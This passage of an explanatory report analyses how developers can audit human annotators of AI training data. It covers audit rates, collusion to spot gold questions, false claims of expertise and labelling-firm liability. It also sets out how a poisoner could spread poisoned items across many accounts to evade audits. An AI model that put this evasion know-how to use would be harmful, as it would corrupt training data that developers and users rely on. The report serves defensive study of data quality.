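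Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's guarantees assume that people always come from the same population. A new chatbot that makes faking easier would break that assumption. The developer could restart its learning after each change, but it would then have fewer rounds to learn from. If conditions changed every 100 rounds, the average shortfalls would be about 0.1 for √T and 0.22 for T^(2/3), again ignoring constants, and auditing for more years would not reduce them.

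### Providers who miscalculate

An annotator might know the audit rate and still misjudge whether faking pays. The Boston port system allowed for mistakes of this kind. The usual model of them is *quantal response*, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(s × payoff),

where s measures how sensitive people are to differences in payoff. At s = 0 they choose at random, and as s grows they come closer to always picking the best option.

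This removes the sharp threshold for deterrence. With s = 2 per dollar, an annotator audited at 6.25% fakes half her batches, because honest work and faking are worth the same to her. At 12.5%, faking leaves her $2 worse off on average than honest work, and she fakes less than 2% of her batches. At the earlier costs of $3 per audit and $30 of harm per undetected fake, doubling the audit rate cuts the developer's loss from about $14.40 per batch to under $1. Auditing just above the threshold is cheap, but it works only if annotators calculate almost perfectly.

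Experiments with people support planning for such mistakes. In 2011, Rong Yang and colleagues had volunteers play an online game in which they chose which guarded gate to attack. Guarding plans based on quantal response did better than plans that assumed the players calculated perfectly. The players weren't annotators risking their income, so a developer can't take a value of s from these results and would have to estimate it from how its own annotators respond to different rates.

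### Providers who mislead the learner

If the developer learns from annotators' behaviour, annotators have a reason to mislead it. In the three-target example, the provider expects to gain 2.44 under the developer's best policy. She can pretend that corrupting safety data is worth 30 to her instead of 10. When the developer tries a coverage of 0.5 on safety and 0.1 on coding, she corrupts safety, although corrupting coding would gain her 4.4 more. The developer concludes that only heavy auditing will stop her from corrupting safety, so it spends its whole budget there. She then corrupts the unaudited coding data and gains 6 every round.

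In 2019, Gan, Guo and colleagues found that this kind of deception usually leads the defender to the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which in the example is to spend everything on safety. The defender could have calculated that policy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it has gained nothing by trying to learn. Their remedy is for the defender to decide in advance how it will respond to each thing it might learn, allowing for the fact that the attacker may be pretending.

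A simpler deception is to cheat less while the developer is deciding how much to audit. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that people who expect to return could do this, and they point to delayed feedback as a remedy. If a labelling firm waits six months before lowering its audit rate in response to good behaviour, an annotator has to go six months without faking before she benefits. The delay works best if she is impatient or may soon leave, but an outsider running a long poisoning campaign might be willing to wait.

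## Many providers at once: mixed populations, collusion and multiple accounts

Most of the examples so far have involved one provider. When a developer deals with thousands, a fixed number of audits becomes less effective as more people cheat. Annotators can also share what they know about the checks, and one person can pose as fifty by using multiple accounts.

### False claims of expertise

Labelling firms pay specialists more than generalists, which gives a generalist a reason to claim a qualification she doesn't have. Das, Yu and Zhang analyse such claims in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. Their examples are benefits and loans, so applying the model to annotators is an inference. Each person claims a type, such as "expert", and the claim sets her pay. The developer commits in advance to an audit rate for each claim. Someone who falsely claims type k can expect

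pay(k) − (audit rate for k) × penalty(k).

To bring that payoff down to a chosen level u, the developer needs an audit rate of

(pay(k) − u) / penalty(k).

Suppose a task pays a generalist 1 and an expert 2, and a generalist loses 4, including her pay, if an audit exposes her false claim to be an expert. An honest generalist earns 1, so the developer sets u at 1 and audits (2 − 1) / 4 = 25% of expert claims, which means she gains nothing on average by lying.

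The same formula applies to false claims about where someone lives. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, puts the average pay for data work in Brazil below $2 an hour. If an annotator there could earn $16 an hour by claiming to live in the United States, she would make $640 in a 40-hour week instead of $80. If exposure cost her only that week's pay, the developer would have to check 87.5% of such claims every week to deter her. It would do better to threaten her with the loss of future work as well.

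The generalist in the first example is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the audit rate is exactly 25%. Standard security games assume that an indifferent person does whatever is best for the defender. Das, Yu and Zhang instead assume that everyone settles on the equilibrium that is worst for the developer. In their version of the example, half the people are generalists, an audit costs 1, and the developer gets work worth 4 from a real expert, 3 from an honest generalist and nothing from a false expert. The developer's average payoff per person is about 1.88 if the rate is just above 25%, but 0.25 if it is exactly 25%. No rate is optimal, because any rate above 25% keeps generalists honest and could be lowered slightly to save money, but the developer can get as close to the best possible payoff as it likes.

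With more than two pay grades, an audit policy can deter some people from lying but not others. Suppose three grades pay 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty for a false claim that is audited is 4. If the developer audits 10% of claims to the middle grade and 30% of claims to the top one, falsely claiming the middle grade earns 1.6 on average and falsely claiming the top grade earns 1.8. People in the lowest grade would earn only 1 by telling the truth, so they all claim the top grade, while people in the middle grade tell the truth because it earns them 2.

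Das, Yu and Zhang prove that every policy divides people at a threshold like this. Those whose honest pay exceeds the best payoff from lying are truthful, and those whose honest pay is lower make whichever false claim pays best. The developer never needs to audit claims to the lowest grade, since nobody gains by making one falsely. It could also cut its audit rate for the middle grade to just over 5%, and a false middle claim would still be worth less than 1.8. Because of this structure, a developer with five grades has only 30 candidate policies to compare when looking for a good one.

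A developer is sometimes better off tolerating false claims than auditing. With the payoffs in the two-grade example, this is true when fewer than about 6% of annotators are generalists, because auditing the many real experts costs more than the few false claims do.

### Everyone lying at once

Das, Yu and Zhang find that a developer that can buy unlimited audits at a fixed price gains nothing by waiting to see how many people claim to be experts before it sets its audit rates. People respond only to the rates they end up facing, and the developer could have announced those rates at the start. The proof assumes that the developer knows the true mix of types, that no single person's claim noticeably changes the total, and that penalties don't rise faster than pay in percentage terms. A flat penalty meets the last condition.

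Waiting is more useful when the number of audits is limited. If 300 of 1,000 annotators are experts and everyone is honest, auditing slightly more than 25% of the expert claims takes about 75 audits. But each false claim lowers the chance that any other claim is audited. If all 1,000 annotators claim to be experts, 75 audits cover only 7.5% of the claims, and lying becomes worthwhile.

By the paper's formula, everyone claiming to be an expert remains an equilibrium unless the developer can run more than 250 audits. With a larger budget, the developer can announce that if more than 300 people claim to be experts, it will use all its audits on those claims. Then no one gains by lying, even if everyone else lies. The developer would still expect to use only about 75 audits, so it could pay an outside auditor to keep the rest in reserve.

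These results assume that audits are always correct. If an audit caught only 80% of false experts, the audit rate in the two-grade example would rise from 25% to about 31%. The model also assumes so many people that no one person affects the total, which fits a platform with thousands of annotators better than a project with 20 lawyers. Das, Yu and Zhang leave smaller groups and unreliable audits to future work.

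Because their audits never produce false accusations, they find that a harsher penalty can only help the developer and everyone combined. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, whose audits sometimes do produce them, find that a planner who counts the harm to the falsely accused prefers milder penalties. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's result is probably the better guide for checks on expertise, which can go wrong when, for example, a reviewer doesn't recognise a foreign degree.

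### Pooling information about gold questions

Annotators can fake expertise alone, but they may gain more by cooperating. Because experts have to write gold questions, a developer usually has few of these questions and shows each one to many annotators, while ordinary tasks go to only a few annotators. Annotators who compare the tasks they received can therefore guess that a task many of them have seen is a gold question.

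Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, designed a browser plug-in that does this automatically. In a job they describe as realistic, each of 2,000 ordinary tasks goes to three workers, and all workers draw from the same 100 gold questions. Each worker gets ten gold questions at the start and one on every later page. If 100 workers share the job equally, each gold question appears about 17 times. The plug-in shows workers which questions to concentrate on but doesn't provide the answers.

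The researchers simulated the plug-in on records of two real jobs in which people had classified political sentences. They assumed that every worker used it and spent time only on the tasks it flagged. In the larger job, with 230 workers and about 76,000 answers, 4.3% of the questions were gold questions. Once the plug-in had collected enough data, workers took about half as long, and their accuracy on gold questions fell by only 4%. In some versions of the other job, they took only a fifth of the time. In both jobs, average accuracy on gold questions stayed above the 70% that workers needed to keep working, so the checks would have missed widespread guessing.

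The time saved depends heavily on the assumption that everyone takes part. In a longer version of the study from 2020, Checco, Bates and Demartini estimate that if only 10% of workers used the plug-in, they would save almost no time. The attack is therefore a bigger threat on a platform whose workers already share a forum than on one whose workers don't know each other.

Real workers also behaved better than the simulated ones. The 2020 version reports an experiment with 244 people, some of whom had a plug-in that flagged every gold question. Those with the plug-in spent longer on the flagged questions but did no worse on the others, and their overall accuracy was 87%, compared with 79% for people without it. Checco and colleagues suggest that people worked better when they weren't worrying about hidden tests. But the participants knew that the job's designer had supplied the plug-in, which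 may have made them more careful, so the result is weak evidence about workers who install such a tool to save time.

None of the proposed countermeasures is both cheap and effective:

| Countermeasure | Effect or cost |
|---|---|
| Raising gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% of the job | Slows the attack, but adds an estimated 54% to the cost of the work |
| Always showing the least-seen gold question | No significant effect in a simulation |
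| Collecting more answers to each ordinary task | Limited effect, and the extra answers cost money |
| Generating new gold questions automatically | Ideal if they look different enough, but expensive to set up |
| Penalising people who answer quickly | Also punishes honest workers who are fast |
| Keeping the same workers for longer | Fewer people see each gold question, and experience may improve their work |

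Peer prediction would not reliably stop the collusion either, since workers could also agree on a shortcut for the tasks that aren't tests.

Expert review avoids the problem because the developer can choose what to recheck after the work arrives, but it needs far more checks when comparisons are close. Repeating an annotator's own comparisons only partly avoids it. She can't learn from other people's records which comparisons she will see twice, but a program on her own computer could store her first answer.

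### One person with many accounts

Someone who controls several accounts can share information without trusting anyone else. The larger benefit for a poisoner is that losing one account leaves the others untouched. A 1% audit at 50% accuracy removed an average of about 178 of 250 poisoned items when they all came from one source. Suppose the poisoner instead spreads them over 50 accounts, with five items in each, and the developer deletes everything from any account it catches. The chance of catching a given account is

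1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)⁵ ≈ 2.5%,

so the poisoner loses about 1.2 accounts on average, and with them about six of the 250 items.

| Accounts | Poisoned items in each | Chance of catching at least one account | Average number of items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 71% | 178 |
| 10 | 25 | 71% | 29 |
| 50 | 5 | 71% | 6 |
| 250 | 1 | 71% | 1.25 |

The number of accounts doesn't change the developer's chance of finding something, but with more accounts, a discovery leads to fewer items being removed. To protect itself, the developer needs to work out which accounts belong together. If it could link half of the 50 accounts to any one it caught, the average number of items removed would rise from 6 to roughly 90. It could link accounts through shared payment details or unusual mistakes they have in common.

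The same problem exists in federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Jeong and Oh, 2025) describes FoolsGold, a method that gives less weight to participants whose contributions are suspiciously alike. Applied directly to annotation, this method would penalise careful annotators, because they give the same answers to questions with clear answers. Agreement on the same wrong answers would be better evidence of collusion or multiple accounts, though two annotators may also misunderstand the guidelines in the same way.

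### Making new accounts expensive

The developer can also try to stop people from opening many accounts, usually with identity checks and interviews. At Mercor's claimed acceptance rate of 1% to 2%, getting 50 accounts would take at least 2,500 applications. But coaching makes interviews easier to pass, and Bianet found applicants asking on Reddit how to pass Mercor's. Identity checks also can't stop a poisoner from paying 50 real people to apply.

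These checks also create risks for honest workers. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* describes a 2026 data breach at Mercor that appears to have exposed identity documents and recordings of users' faces and voices. Someone with that material could try to impersonate a Mercor contractor at another firm, so one company's identity check may have made other companies' checks less reliable. Contractors filed five lawsuits after the breach. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, reports that noyb filed the complaints under European data protection law against Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, alleging invasive biometric checks, among other things.

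With a $40 entry deposit, an audit rate of 6.25% would deter even someone with a throwaway account from faking, because she would have enough to lose. But the deposit would do little against the poisoner with 50 accounts, who would put down $2,000 and lose only about $50 of it on average. A non-refundable fee of $40 per account would cost that poisoner the full $2,000. If preparing the attack costs another $500 and success is worth $5,000, the poisoner would attack only if the chance of success was above 50%.

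Either charge is hard on honest newcomers. Someone who earns $16 an hour has to work two and a half hours to earn $40, and she may have to pay it weeks before she gets any tasks. A firm that keeps forfeited deposits also profits from each accusation, so an outside party should hold the money, and the firm shouldn't receive it when someone fails an audit.

Probation makes newcomers put in time before their data counts in full. If each new account had to complete 40 hours of good work first, 50 accounts would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The poisoner would earn wages for those hours, though, and might get a chatbot to do much of the work. Honest newcomers would lose $200 each if the firm paid them $16 an hour instead of $21 during the 40 hours. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, reports that US data workers already complain about unpaid training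 time.

Probation also fails if the checks stop when it ends, because a patient cheat can behave until then. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* found that, on tasks such as marking objects in images, testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than doing only one or the other. The test questions gave workers feedback, and adding warnings and bonuses helped further. The study concerns variable effort rather than sabotage, so it is better evidence that such tests keep annotators careful than that they stop poisoners.

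### Labelling firms in the middle

A developer often can't apply these remedies itself, because it buys its data from a labelling firm. The firm reviews its annotators' work, and the developer checks what the firm delivers. Dias cites an investigation by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, that found at least 30 data-work companies supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Workers often don't know who the final client is, and clients usually don't disclose their suppliers, so outsiders can rarely tell who checked a given dataset.

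Having many suppliers weakens the usual penalties. An annotator dismissed by one firm can apply to another, and one who works for two firms may supply the same developer twice without the developer knowing. A shared blacklist would close both gaps, but a mistaken dismissal could then end an honest annotator's career.

How much the firm checks its annotators' work depends on what it loses when the developer finds bad work. Suppose the developer pays $1,000 for a delivery of 20 batches from 20 annotators, or $50 a batch. The developer checks one batch at random and recognises a fake 80% of the time. If the firm does no checking, 5% of the annotators fake their batches. The firm could deter them by auditing just over 6.25% of batches. At $3 per audit, this would cost about $3.75 per delivery.

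| If the developer finds a fake | Firm's average loss per delivery without its own audits | Cost of its own audits | Does the firm audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses to pay for that batch | $2 | $3.75 | No |
| It refuses to pay for the whole delivery | $40 | $3.75 | Yes |

Making the firm liable for the whole delivery makes the developer's single check much more effective. The firm can also trace bad work to the person who did it, which the developer may not be able to do.

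But errors become more expensive too. If the developer's reviewer wrongly fails 10% of honest batches, a firm whose annotators are all honest loses $100 on an average delivery. It would have to raise its prices or stop selling to that developer. Requiring a second, independent reviewer to confirm each failure would reduce the loss to about $10. Liability for a whole delivery also gives the firm a reason to keep quiet if it discovers a fake after sending the data. To address this, the developer could charge the firm only for the bad batch when the firm reports it.

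Reports from 2025 and 2026 show that some firms punish annotators, but they contain less about what developers do to firms. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes contractors who lost work on OpenAI's models because they used AI tools. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 people. Uber now supplies contractors for AI training, and Bitter (2026) interviewed four of them for *High pay, chaotic scheduling*. Uber had recently let two of them go, and three had worked on projects for Google.

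According to internal Scale AI documents, reported by the magazine Inc and relayed by Futurism, the firm ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" to train Google's AI systems in 2023 and 2024. The firm planned to staff it with experts in the relevant fields, but contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and chatbot text, and in many cases were still paid. The model would predict this for a firm that loses little when its checks fail, but Scale AI may simply have grown faster than it could hire reviewers.

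Meta paused all its work with Mercor after the 2026 breach, as Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports. This is the clearest recent case of a client penalising a whole firm, although it had nothing to do with data quality. It shows that a large client can impose such a penalty, but a pause also takes work away from contractors who had done nothing wrong.

### What federated learning suggests about penalties

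In federated learning, as with labelling firms, a central organisation judges contributions whose production it can't watch. Kim, Jeong and Oh measure how much participants could gain by improving their scores without improving the model, and how strong sanctions must be to keep that gain below a tolerable level τ. In simplified form, the required strength is

r² / (2τ) − λ, or zero if that is negative.

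Here r is the part of the reward unrelated to real improvement, and λ measures how strongly gaming is already discouraged without extra sanctions. With r = 2, τ = 0.1 and λ = 5, the required strength is 15. Halving r reduces it to zero. Kim, Jeong and Oh therefore recommend first tying rewards more closely to real performance, for example with private tests and random challenges, and strengthening sanctions only if that isn't enough. For a labelling firm, this could mean paying for work that passes a random expert review instead of for tracked hours.

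The paper also distinguishes rules that keep each participant honest from rules that no group can beat by colluding, a harder standard. Gold questions can meet the first standard and fail the second, as the browser plug-in showed. The paper's evidence comes only from simulations, and its formulas assume that small changes in behaviour have smooth effects, so the numbers wouldn't carry over to annotators.

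Punishing a whole group may drive out its honest members. In one of the simulations, taking part was worth more when more participants did. If more than half took part at first, everyone ended up joining, and if fewer than half did, everyone left. An annotator's pay doesn't normally depend on how honest her colleagues are, but it would if a labelling firm responded to a refused delivery by withholding pay from all 20 annotators. An honest annotator would then lose her pay 4% of the time if 5% of the annotators were faking, and 40% of the time if half were. As honest annotators left, the other honest ones would have more reason to leave too, and the firm would be left with the annotators who fake. The firm can avoid this by paying for every batch that passes its own review, even when the developer refuses the delivery.
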